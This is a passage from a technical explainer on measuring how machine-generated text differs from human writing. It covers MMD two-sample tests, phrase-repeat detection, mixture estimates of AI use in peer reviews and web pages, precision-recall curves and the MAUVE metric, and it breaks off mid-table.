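The texts must also all come from the same source. An account may mix its owner's posts with generated ones, and even a single machine text may contain sentences typical of people. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) models these sentences as draws from the human distribution and proves that detection needs more sentences as their share rises. If half of a model's sentences, at random places, are human-like, the distance per sentence halves, so by the 1/TV² rule a judge needs four times as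 many sentences.

The formula describes the best possible test. This test multiplies the probabilities of all n texts under P, does the same under Q, and picks the source with the larger product, but nobody can compute P. A real detector whose scores follow the same distribution for human and machine text does no better than chance, even with a million texts.

Estimating the probabilities from small samples can exaggerate the difference between two sets of texts. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated them by counting phrases in human passages and in GPT-2's continuations, and found that the estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 to 0.97 as the phrases grew from one word to six. But the same calculation would also make two sets of human passages look very different, because most long phrases occur only once in a small sample and the two sets would have few in common.

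### Comparing two piles of text

A two-sample test deals with this problem by asking whether two collections differ more than two collections from the same source would. One common way to measure the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a function k, called a kernel, that says how similar two texts are. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, give the formula, in which X and X′ are independent human texts and Y and Y′ are independent machine texts:

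$$MMD^2=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Y,Y')]-2E[k(X,Y)]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity among human texts, plus the average similarity among machine texts, minus twice the average similarity between human and machine texts. If the two distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The second term compares the model's texts with one another, which no score for a single text does. It is large when the model has collapsed and keeps producing similar texts.

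In the four-sentence world, let k be 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator has ten human texts (four As and two each of B, C and D) and ten machine texts, all A.

- Of the 45 pairs of human texts, 9 match, which gives 0.2.
- All 45 pairs of machine texts match, which gives 1.
- Of the 100 pairs with one text from each group, 40 match, which gives 0.4.

The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.2 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.4. To check whether chance could explain this value, the evaluator shuffles all twenty texts, deals them into two new piles of ten and computes the value again. If the sources were the same, the original division would be as likely as any other. Only about 1.1% of the possible deals give a value as high as 0.4, namely those that put every B, C and D in the same pile.

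With half as many texts, say A, A, B, C and D from people and five As from the model, about 17% of deals produce two groups as different as the original ones, so the test is inconclusive. Five As were enough for strong suspicion earlier, but that calculation used the exact human probabilities. An evaluator who has only a sample of human writing needs more machine text to reach the same confidence.

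Exact matching cannot usefully measure similarity between longer texts, because almost no two are identical. Zhang and colleagues instead use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), then compare embeddings with a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. They train part of the kernel to make human and machine text easier to tell apart.

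This training becomes unstable when the machine texts come from several models. The kernel has to treat all the machine texts as similar, even though two models may write quite differently, and the estimated discrepancy then varies a lot from sample to sample. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by leaving the similarity among machine texts out of the training objective. They put it back for the test, which would otherwise lose its most direct evidence of mode collapse.

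*Hacking Generative Perplexity* shows that comparing collections can reverse a ranking. It reports energy distance, which compares distances within and between two collections, much as MMD compares similarities. Periodic-400, the repeated word list, narrowly beat the diffusion model Plaid on generative perplexity, but its energy distance from real text is 28.60, while Plaid's is 0.43.

### Ordinary phrases that come back too often

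A collection can also help find the machine texts within it. For *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021), Gallé, Rozen and colleagues took paragraphs from 100 popular books on Project Gutenberg, an online library, and prompted GPT-2 with the first two sentences of each paragraph. They mixed GPT-2's continuations with an equal number by the original authors, cut each passage to 300 characters, and looked for repeated phrases.

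The analysis covered phrases of at least 20 characters that occurred at least three times and were not part of a longer repeated phrase. Examples from the GPT-2 text include "I could hardly tell what" and "they had nothing to do with". Anyone might write these, and no text contained more than one of the repeats, but GPT-2 repeated such phrases more often than the novelists did.

The signal is weak. Of the texts that contained a repeat, 58% came from GPT-2 Large when it used nucleus sampling and 71% when it used top-k sampling, compared with 50% in the whole collection. Gallé and colleagues therefore used the repeats only as a starting point:

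1. Pick 20 of the repeated phrases at random, and provisionally label every text that contains one as machine-written.
2. Take the same number of other texts as human examples.
3. Train a classifier on these rough labels.
4. Repeat with new phrases, up to 100 times, and rank all the texts by how many classifiers call them machine-written.

Among the 5,000 highest-ranked texts, more than 80% were from GPT-2 Large when it used nucleus sampling, and more than 90% when it used top-k. The classifiers must have learned other patterns that occurred alongside the repeats. These results relied on a small set of texts known to be human for step 2. When Gallé and colleagues instead drew the human examples at random from the mixed collection, so that about half were by GPT-2, precision for nucleus sampling was around 80% for the first 100 texts and lower after that.

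Half of the collection was machine-written, which favors the method. In a balanced collection, a rate of 58% means that a repeat multiplies the odds of machine origin by about 1.4. If only 5% of the texts were machine-written and repeats were equally informative, about 7% of the texts with a repeat would be machine-written, and the classifiers would be trained on labels that were nearly all wrong.

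### Estimating a share without labelling any text

Someone who wants to know how much of a collection is machine-written doesn't have to find the machine texts. Suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences, and a researcher finds it in 2% of the sentences in some collection. The machine share must then be

$$\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{human rate}}{\text{machine rate}-\text{human rate}}=\frac{2-1}{11-1}=10\%$$

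In 10,000 sentences, the word would appear in 90 of the 9,000 human-written sentences and 110 of the 1,000 machine-written ones. If someone used the word to accuse individual authors of using a machine, 45% of the accusations would be wrong, and 89% of the machine-written sentences would be missed. An estimate of the total number of machine-written sentences can still be accurate.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this idea to peer reviews for AI conferences, using every non-technical adjective at once. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as the human reference. For the machine reference, they gave a language model the same papers and review questions. In each reference they counted how often every adjective appeared in a sentence. The human probability of a sentence x is then a product over the whole list of adjectives t, with p(t)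 as the human rate:

$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\prod_{t\notin x}(1-p(t))$$

The machine probability Q(x) has the same form with the machine rates. If a share α of the collection is machine text, each sentence comes from the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

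Multiplying the rates assumes that adjectives occur independently, which they don't. Liang and colleagues tested how much this and other simplifications matter by mixing human and machine reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% machine-written, and estimating the machine-written share. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. On reviews similar to its training data, a BERT classifier that labelled each sentence and counted the results was off by up to 6.2 points, compared with at most 1.8 for the mixture method.

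Here are their estimates of the share of sentences that a language model had written or substantially changed:

| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The estimates for reviews written before ChatGPT's release should be close to zero, so they indicate the method's bias. Reviews for journals in the Nature family showed no significant rise. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed, but reviews that ChatGPT had expanded from a person's outline did count toward it.

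The check on known mixtures is limited because it uses machine reviews made in much the same way as the reference, while actual reviewers may use other models and prompts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two studies of this type that estimated the machine share of the same computer science abstracts at 35% and 18%. The choice of human reference also matters. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares a pooled benchmark with separate ones for each country and field.

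### The latest figures

The conference estimates describe the first year or so after ChatGPT. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) has since applied the approach to scientific papers, consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases by companies and the United Nations. For peer review, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from a detector, which classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. That figure counts whole reviews, so it doesn't show that use has merely doubled since 2024.

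Surveying reviewers provides a separate check. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey at another conference, ICML 2026, in which 22.5% of respondents who were completely banned from using language models admitted to using one. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, and those who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran detectors on more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for detector errors. The correction works like the "commendable" example, with a detector's flag in place of the word. If a detector flags 90% of machine pages, 5% of human pages and 25% of a collection, the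 machine share is (25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 23.5%.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the error rates separately for different languages and kinds of page, using labelled texts and pages from before 2022, when people wrote almost everything. In August 2026, the share of machine-generated text ranged from 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, to 27.5% on the least connected, such as small-business sites. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years.

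Holzwarth and colleagues got a much higher figure for biomedical papers, with a method that needs no machine-written reference. They started from 379 style words that became more common after ChatGPT, and extended each word's trend from 2018–2022 to predict how many papers would contain it if language models didn't exist. "These" was predicted to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but appeared in 50%. Its rate in machine-assisted abstracts is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of abstracts must be machine-assisted.

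A set of words gives a tighter limit, because a machine-assisted paper is very likely to contain at least one of them. For the main text of papers from December 2025, the limit was 89%, meaning that papers with none of the chosen words were only 11% as common as the old trend predicted. A paper counts even if its authors had help with only one paragraph. In random passages of 255 words, the estimates were 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

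The 89% depends heavily on the predicted trend. If scientists had picked up the new vocabulary from one another's papers, and this had halved the number of papers without any of the words, the method would estimate 50% machine assistance even if nobody had used a language model. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be slower and smaller than the effect of direct editing, and note that some authors now avoid the best-known words, which lowers the estimate. They also cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing, close to the 77% estimated from word counts for all of 2025.

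## How does MAUVE compare two whole distributions?

To compute MAUVE, an evaluator sorts human and machine texts into groups of similar texts, counts how many from each source fall into each group, and turns the two sets of counts into a single score. The score is 1 if the counts match exactly and close to 0 if no group contains texts from both sources. Unlike HUSE, MAUVE needs neither human raters nor the model's probabilities, so it also works for nucleus sampling and for chat services that return only text. Most of its components come from research on image generation, where many models can't assign a probability to an image and researchers have only samples.

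### A distance that mixes up the two errors

The Fréchet distance is a widely used score for image generators. An evaluator turns each image into an embedding (a list of numbers from a neural network), fits a multidimensional bell curve to the real images and another to the generated ones, and computes

$$\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

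where μ is the mean of each set of embeddings, Σ is its covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each embedding were a single number, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 produces too narrow a range of images, and its distance is 0.25. One with a standard deviation of 1.5 produces many images unlike any real one, and its distance is also 0.25.

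Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) showed in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* that this happens with real generators. They compared two models that generated handwritten digits and had similar Fréchet distances, 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but left out some of the ten, while the other seemed to cover all ten but its digits were poorly formed. In a more controlled test, they used real photographs in place of generated ones, with a reference set of five kinds of object. A set missing one of these kinds (a coverage error) and a set with a sixth kind added (a quality error) had similar Fréchet distances from the reference set.

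The same is true of any score that gives one number and treats the two sources alike, including the maximum mean discrepancy. A low Fréchet distance may mean that the images are realistic, varied, or anything in between (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019, *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*).

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed using two numbers. In the simplest case, precision is the share of the model's output that people could have produced, and recall is the share of human output that the model could have produced. Here are three models from the four-sentence world, where people write A with probability 0.4 and B, C and D with probability 0.2 each:

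| | Total variation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish one time in five | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Never writes D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always writes A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

Total variation is the same for the first two models, but their precision and recall differ. Precision, unlike KL(Q|P), shows no quality error for the model that always writes A.

These simple definitions of precision and recall depend only on which texts each source can produce. Suppose people write two kinds of text equally often, and a model writes the first kind 90% of the time and the second kind 10%. Both can produce the same texts, so precision and recall are both 1, even though the distributions differ. It isn't obvious whether to count this difference as too much of the first kind or too little of the second.

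Sajjadi and colleagues allow both answers, and everything in between. They split each source into a part μ that the two have in common and a remainder:

$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here α is the precision and β the recall. If μ is the model's own distribution, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56, so all of the model's text is good but it covers only 56% of human writing. If μ is the human distribution, recall is 1 and precision is 0.2, so the model covers everything but 80% of its output is surplus text of the first kind. Other choices of μ give the points of a curve between these two. To trace it, vary a number t from near zero upwards and compute

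$$\alpha(t)=\sum_y\min\big(tP(y),Q(y)\big)\qquad \beta(t)=\frac{\alpha(t)}{t}$$

At t = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 − TV, which is 0.6 in this example.

Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019) prove in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* that the precision and recall at each point on the curve are weighted sums of the two error rates of an optimal classifier. If the classifier flags a text whenever Q(y) is larger than tP(y), then the precision α(t) is t times the share of human text it flags, plus the share of machine text it misses. The error rates of an imperfect detector give upper limits on precision and recall. For GPT-4.1, Pangram's results imply that both are at most 0.013 at t = 1, apart from sampling error.

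Comparing exact images would give nearly every model a score close to zero, which isn't much use for ranking them. Sajjadi and colleagues instead embedded the real and generated images, sorted them together into 20 clusters, and applied the formulas to the share of real images and the share of generated images that fell in each cluster. MAUVE uses the same method for text, with more clusters.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues returned to the simple definitions of precision and recall, which depend only on what each source can produce. They draw a sphere around each real image's embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. This version has become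 popular for images, but, as in the two-kinds example, it ignores how often each source produces something.

It also gave odd results for text. When Pillutla and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's continuations of web pages in their 2023 journal paper, precision fell as the models got larger, so the smallest model looked the most human. Nucleus sampling had lower precision and higher recall than plain sampling, although one would expect the reverse because it cuts off improbable tokens.

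### Divergence frontiers

Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, found a more general way to draw such curves. They introduced a third distribution, R, and measured how poorly it approximates both the distribution of human text, P, and that of the model's text, Q. With KL divergence, the two measures are KL(P|R) and KL(Q|R). Setting R equal to P makes the first zero, but the second is then KL(Q|P), which may be infinite. Setting R equal to Q does the reverse. The divergence frontier is the set of best compromises, where no other choice of R would lower both divergences.

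The best compromises turn out to be mixtures of the two sources,

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$$

with λ between 0 and 1. To see why, weight the two costs by λ and 1 − λ. For any R,

$$\lambda KL(P|R)+(1-\lambda)KL(Q|R)=\lambda KL(P|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)KL(Q|R_\lambda)+KL(R_\lambda|R)$$

Only the last term on the right depends on R. It can't be negative, and it is zero when R is the mixture, so no other distribution gives a lower weighted sum.

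Djolonga and colleagues use the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The precision and recall of Sajjadi and colleagues and those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues correspond to opposite extremes of this family. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) have since built on the classifier approach to bring most versions of precision and recall into one framework, in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*.

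### From a curve to a score

In 2021 Pillutla and colleagues applied the KL frontier to text and reduced it to one number. The mixture deals with the infinite values that make KL divergence so awkward for language models. Since R_λ contains λP, the ratio P(y)/R_λ(y) can't exceed 1/λ, and so

$$KL(P|R_\lambda)\le\log\frac{1}{\lambda}\qquad KL(Q|R_\lambda)\le\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.5, neither divergence can exceed log 2, or about 0.69, even if the model never writes some things that people write.

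The divergences can still grow without limit as λ approaches 0 or 1. Pillutla and colleagues therefore turn each one into a number between 0 and 1, and plot the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,KL(Q|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,KL(P|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

for all λ between 0 and 1. They add the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) to complete the curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. If Q equals P, both coordinates are always 1 and the area is 1. The constant c is normally 5.

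In the four-sentence world, MAUVE computed without clustering is 0.17 for the model that always writes A and 0.75 for the one that writes gibberish one time in five. Total variation ranks the two models in the same order. Both MAUVE scores are finite, even though each model had an infinite KL divergence in one direction.

The model that never writes D scores 0.75, the same as the gibberish model, because swapping P and Q doesn't change MAUVE. The score therefore has the weakness that Sajjadi and colleagues set out to remove. The curves behind the two scores are mirror images with the same area. When λ is close to 0, the gibberish model's curve is near (1, 0.33) and the other model's is near (1, 0). When λ is close to 1, they are near (0, 1) and (0.33, 1). An evaluator who wants to know which error a model makes has to look at the curve as well as the score.

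The constant c spreads the scores out. Two sources with nothing in common score 0.5 when c = 1 and 0.004 when c = 5. Pillutla and colleagues say that changing c doesn't change how the models rank, but this is guaranteed only if their curves don't cross.

### From texts to histograms

For real text, the calculation goes like this:

1. Collect about 5,000 human texts and 5,000 model texts. In the main experiment, the human texts were web pages, and GPT-2 wrote its own continuation of the first 35 tokens of each page.
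2. Run every text through a language model to get its embedding.
3. Sort all 10,000 embeddings together into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 500 centres among the embeddings and assigns each text to the nearest one.
4. Work out what share of the human texts and what share of the model texts is in each cluster. These two histograms take the place of P and Q.
5. Compute the points of the curve for evenly spaced values of λ, and measure the area.

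With only two clusters, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the human texts split evenly, so P = (0.5, 0.5), while 90% of the model's texts are in the first cluster, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is R = (0.7, 0.3), and

$$KL(P|R)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.3}=0.087$$

$$KL(Q|R)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3}=0.116$$

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.56, 0.65). Other values of λ fill in the rest of the curve:

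| λ | From KL(Q\|R) | From KL(P\|R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The area under the whole curve is about 0.67. With c = 1 it would be 0.98, for exactly the same texts.

Sorting texts into clusters discards information. If k-means had put all the texts in this example into one cluster, each histogram would be a single bar and the score would be 1. Djolonga and colleagues prove that grouping can never make two distributions look less alike, as long as the evaluator knows the true share of each source's texts in each group.

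A model can therefore have a high MAUVE score even if a detector identifies nearly all of its texts. The model in the earlier example puts an em dash in every text but otherwise writes like people. Texts with and without an em dash probably have similar embeddings, so they would often end up in the same clusters, and the habit would barely lower the model's score. That is reasonable for a habit few readers would mind, but a serious fault would also barely lower the score if the embeddings didn't reflect it.

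### Scores for GPT-2

The scores for GPT-2 are now mainly of interest as a test of the metric. The table gives the scores for web pages and people's ratings of how human-like the text was. Higher ratings are better, and human text got 47.3. The ratings don't cover greedy decoding.

| GPT-2 model | Greedy | Plain sampling | Nucleus sampling | Rating, plain | Rating, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
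| Small | 0.008 | 0.589 | 0.878 | −27.5 | −15.8 |
| Medium | 0.012 | 0.373 | 0.915 | −30.8 | −3.4 |
| Large | 0.012 | 0.845 | 0.936 | −6.9 | 12.6 |
| XL | 0.016 | 0.882 | 0.940 | 9.0 | 15.7 |

For every model, greedy decoding gets a MAUVE score close to the minimum of 0.004, plain sampling scores far higher, and nucleus sampling scores highest. Ranking by distance from human perplexity instead puts greedy text from GPT-2 XL ahead of plainly sampled text. The decoder built to match human perplexity with unintelligible text also gets low MAUVE scores, between 0.04 and 0.06 in the 2023 paper.

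Larger models generally score higher, but with plain sampling the medium model scores well below the small one. Raters also preferred the small model's text in that case. For nucleus sampling, the table shows the cutoff with the highest MAUVE score of the four tried, which gives this method a small advantage over plain sampling.

Beam search does almost as badly as greedy decoding. In the 2023 paper, beam search with four candidate texts at a time scored 0.04 on the small model. Preventing it from repeating any four-token phrase raised the score to 0.44, still below the 0.66 for plain sampling in the same comparison. Repetition therefore explains much, but not all, of the low score.

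Pillutla and colleagues also varied the length of the continuations. Because GPT-2 drifts off topic, a good metric should show that longer texts are less like human writing. MAUVE fell steadily with length for all four models. The Fréchet distance, applied to text embeddings, improved with length, and generative perplexity went up and down for some of the models. On generated photographs of faces, MAUVE and the Fréchet distance ranked the generators' settings in the same order, so the disagreement seems to be specific to text.

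### Agreement with human raters

The ratings come from 214 crowdworkers, who compared text from nine sources: four GPT-2 models, each with plain and nucleus sampling, and the human-written web pages. A worker saw the opening of a page and two continuations of up to 256 tokens, and chose on a five-point scale which was more human-like, which was more interesting and which was more sensible. Each of the 36 pairs of sources got 90 judgments. Pillutla and colleagues turned these judgments into one rating per source with a Bradley–Terry model, which infers strength from head-to-head results, as chess ratings do.

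For the eight model settings, the rank correlation between MAUVE and the ratings of human-likeness was 0.952. The two rankings differ on only two pairs. The workers preferred plain sampling from the large model to nucleus sampling from the small one, and plain sampling from the XL model to nucleus sampling from the medium one. In both cases, MAUVE is higher for the smaller model with nucleus sampling.

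The 2023 paper gives a correlation of 0.857 between MAUVE and workers' ratings of how human-like the text was. This is the lowest correlation possible if each score moves up or down by one standard deviation. Calculated the same way, MAUVE's correlation is 0.714 for how interesting the text was and 0.762 for how sensible it was. Closeness to human perplexity has a correlation of 0.810 with human-likeness. With only eight settings to rank, the gap between the two measures is no more than two extra pairs of neighbouring settings in the wrong order. The stronger evidence for preferring MAUVE to perplexity comes from greedy and unintelligible text, which the workers didn't rate.

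Human ratings also can't validate how MAUVE treats coverage errors, because readers don't see them. A trained classifier is a better check here because it learns from many texts. Pillutla and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and decoding method, and compared their accuracy with MAUVE scores. The rank correlation was 0.956 for news articles and 0.905 for stories, at least as high as for any other metric they tried.

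A good ranking doesn't make the scores themselves easy to interpret. The workers rated human text 31.6 points above nucleus sampling from GPT-2 XL, which scores 0.940, and about as far above nucleus sampling from the small model, which scores 0.878. Plain sampling from the medium model scores only 0.373, but its rating is just 15 points below that of nucleus sampling from the small model. A small gap in MAUVE near the top of the scale can therefore correspond to a larger gap in human ratings than a large gap lower down.

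### Other summaries and other ways to estimate

The 2023 journal paper tests how much depends on the particular choices in MAUVE. One alternative to the area under the curve is the integral summary, which averages the weighted costs over all values of λ:

$$FI=2\int_0^1\Big(\lambda\,KL(P|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\,KL(Q|R_\lambda)\Big)d\lambda$$

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it doesn't need the constant c. For the two-cluster example it is 0.14. Another alternative, the midpoint summary, averages the two divergences at λ = 0.5 only. This average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and for the example it is 0.10.

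Pillutla and colleagues also replaced KL divergence with similar measures, including total variation, computed on the clustered texts. The rankings of the GPT-2 settings were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99. The integral summary agreed slightly better with the human-likeness ratings, with a worst-case correlation of 0.929. Plain sampling with the XL model and nucleus sampling with the small model are nearly tied on MAUVE, although the workers much preferred the XL model's text. The integral summary clearly separated these two settings.

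The clusters aren't essential either. All of these measures depend on P(y)/Q(y), the probability that people write a text y divided by the probability that the model does, and there are other ways to estimate this ratio.

- **Nearest neighbours.** Take a model text and look at the texts with the most similar embeddings. If 12 of the nearest 16 are human and 4 are the model's, the estimated ratio is 12/4, or 3.
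- **A classifier.** Train a simple classifier on the embeddings of some of the texts and apply it to the rest. If the two sources are equally common and it gives a text a 75% chance of being human, the ratio is again 3.

With well-chosen settings, both methods had a worst-case correlation with the human-likeness ratings of at least 0.857. But the nearest-neighbour method works only if the evaluator first compresses the embeddings from 1,024 numbers to fewer than about 50, and the result depends on how many numbers are kept. The classifier method did not detect the small model's surprising advantage over the medium one with plain sampling. Neither method could separate nucleus cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95, although the cluster method could. Pillutla and colleagues therefore recommend clusters, which need little tuning, as the default.

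An approach without embeddings did much worse. Pillutla and colleagues tested it by using GPT-2's own probabilities for Q and the unmodified probabilities of GPT-2 XL in place of P. The worst-case correlation with the ratings fell to 0.371, and plain sampling scored higher than nucleus sampling. They conclude that MAUVE works because of the embeddings, not the clusters, contrary to what Pimentel and colleagues had argued.

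### How many clusters, and how many texts?

Using too few clusters groups different kinds of text together, which makes the sources look more alike than they are. With too many, each cluster contains only a handful of texts, so the histograms are unreliable. Djolonga and colleagues had shown that having too few texts per cluster can make two distributions look further apart than they are, because KL divergence is very sensitive to clusters where one source has no texts by chance.

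The 2023 paper puts a limit on the total error. For n texts from each source and k clusters, the expected error of the integral summary is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}+\frac{k}{n}+\frac{1}{k}$$

leaving out constants and a factor of log n on the first two terms. These two terms come from having a limited sample, and 1/k comes from the grouping. The sum is smallest when k is of the order of the cube root of n, which is about 17 for 5,000 texts. With the usual 500 clusters, the three terms are 0.32, 0.10 and 0.002, so nearly all of the limit comes from the size of the sample.

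This suggests that 500 clusters is far too many, but the formula has to hold for every possible pair of distributions, and the sampling error can be much smaller if a few clusters contain most of the texts. For example, if the cluster shares fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the first term shrinks to about log k/√n, which is 0.09 here instead of 0.32. The 1/k term, on the other hand, is optimistic because it assumes the best possible grouping, in which each cluster contains texts with similar values of P(y)/Q(y). Nobody knows those values in advance, and k-means groups texts by their embeddings, so it may need many more clusters to do as well.

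To reduce the problem of empty clusters, the 2023 version of MAUVE adds half a text to every count. The share of human texts in a cluster becomes

$$\frac{\text{number of human texts in the cluster}+\frac{1}{2}}{n+\frac{k}{2}}$$

and the same goes for the model texts. This didn't change the ranking of the GPT-2 settings, but it did change the scores. Nucleus sampling from GPT-2 XL rose from 0.940 to 0.955, and plain sampling from the medium model rose from 0.373 to 0.446. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

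Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts from each source, and the number recommended in their software's documentation is a few thousand. They find that smaller samples tend to give scores that are too high, whereas Djolonga and colleagues warn that the scores can be too low. Both can be right, depending on the settings. With 100 texts from each source and 500 clusters, adding half a text to every cluster adds 250 to each source's histogram. These outnumber the real texts and make the two histograms look alike. Without them, most clusters would contain texts from only one source or from neither, and the sources would look very different.

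MAUVE scores may also miss differences between texts shorter than 256 tokens, and texts of at least 512 tokens are preferable. This rules out many current uses of language models, such as brief chat replies. HUSE's published tests, by contrast, all used single sentences or short replies.

Pillutla and colleagues advise using MAUVE only to compare models under identical conditions. A score of 0.9 means little by itself, because it depends on the number of texts and clusters, the embeddings, the smoothing and c. Even under identical conditions, the score varies from run to run, because k-means and text sampling both involve chance. Nucleus sampling scored 0.940 with GPT-2 XL and 0.936 with GPT-2 Large, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.006 and 0.003, so this difference is no evidence that the larger model is closer to human text.

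They also advise against using MAUVE when only quality matters. A translation system, for example, has to be correct, but its users don't mind if it always picks the same one of several good wordings. That lack of variety would still lower its MAUVE score.

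## What do distribution-level scores respond to, and what do they miss?

A distribution-level score is computed from an embedding or some other summary of each text, so it can only respond to differences that the summary preserves. When Pimentel and colleagues deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from a set of human web pages, the result still scored closer to human writing than the output of GPT-2 XL did. Shuffling the words of the same pages made the score far worse. The formula that compares the two collections of texts seems to matter much less than the summary. Different formulas rank models almost identically when the embedding is fixed, but changing the embedding can move a model from second place to ninth.

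### What clustering throws away

MAUVE replaces P and Q with the shares of human and machine texts in each of about 500 clusters. Every text y belongs to exactly one cluster c, so P(y) is the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within it, P(c)P(y|c), and the same goes for Q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$KL(P|Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}+\sum_c P(c)\sum_{y\in c}P(y|c)\log\frac{P(y|c)}{Q(y|c)}$$

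The KL divergence between two distributions of text is the divergence between their cluster shares plus the average divergence inside the clusters. MAUVE leaves out the second part. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the divergence between cluster shares is a lower bound on the full divergence.

In the four-sentence world, suppose k-means puts A and B in one cluster and C and D in the other, so that 60% of human texts fall in the first cluster and 40% in the second. A model that writes A 20% of the time and B 40%, the reverse of what people do, has the same cluster shares, so the first part is zero and the second is 0.14. A model that writes only A and C, in a ratio of 60 to 40, also matches the cluster shares and gets a perfect MAUVE score, although it never writes B or D and its true KL(P|Q) is infinite.

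In principle, a model could score perfectly by repeating 500 stored texts, one for each cluster. This would be harder in practice, because k-means clusters the human and machine texts together, and many copies of one text would tend to pull a cluster centre away from nearby human texts.

Pimentel and colleagues also checked how loose the bound is. They took 5,000 texts from each of four GPT-2 models and compared the probability the model gave each text with two estimates of it. Estimates from a simple model of five-word phrases correlated strongly with the true probabilities, but the share of texts in the same cluster correlated negatively with them for all four models. They conclude that the cluster-based score is a poor estimate of the divergence and arguably shouldn't be called an approximation of it.

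That seems right, but a good approximation of the true divergence might be a worse metric, because nearly every model that uses nucleus sampling would get close to the worst possible score.

### Embeddings, clusters or formula?

If MAUVE doesn't estimate its own divergence well, its agreement with human ratings needs another explanation. Pimentel and colleagues took the eight GPT-2 settings that crowdworkers had rated for the original MAUVE paper and computed five divergences for each, once with five-word phrase models and once with clusters: both directions of KL divergence, the exponentiated form corresponding to perplexity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and MAUVE's area under the curve. With clusters, all five agreed better with the ratings and varied less from run to run. KL(Q|P) and Jensen–Shannon, both decades old, did slightly better than MAUVE's own formula.

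This rules out the new formula as the reason for MAUVE's success. It doesn't show whether the credit belongs to the clusters or to the embeddings, because the phrase models use neither. MAUVE's nearest-neighbour version, which uses embeddings but no clusters, agrees with the ratings about as well as the default. Pillutla and colleagues kept that version and replaced its embeddings with direct comparisons of wording:

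| How MAUVE represents a text | Worst-case correlation with ratings of human-likeness |
|---|---|
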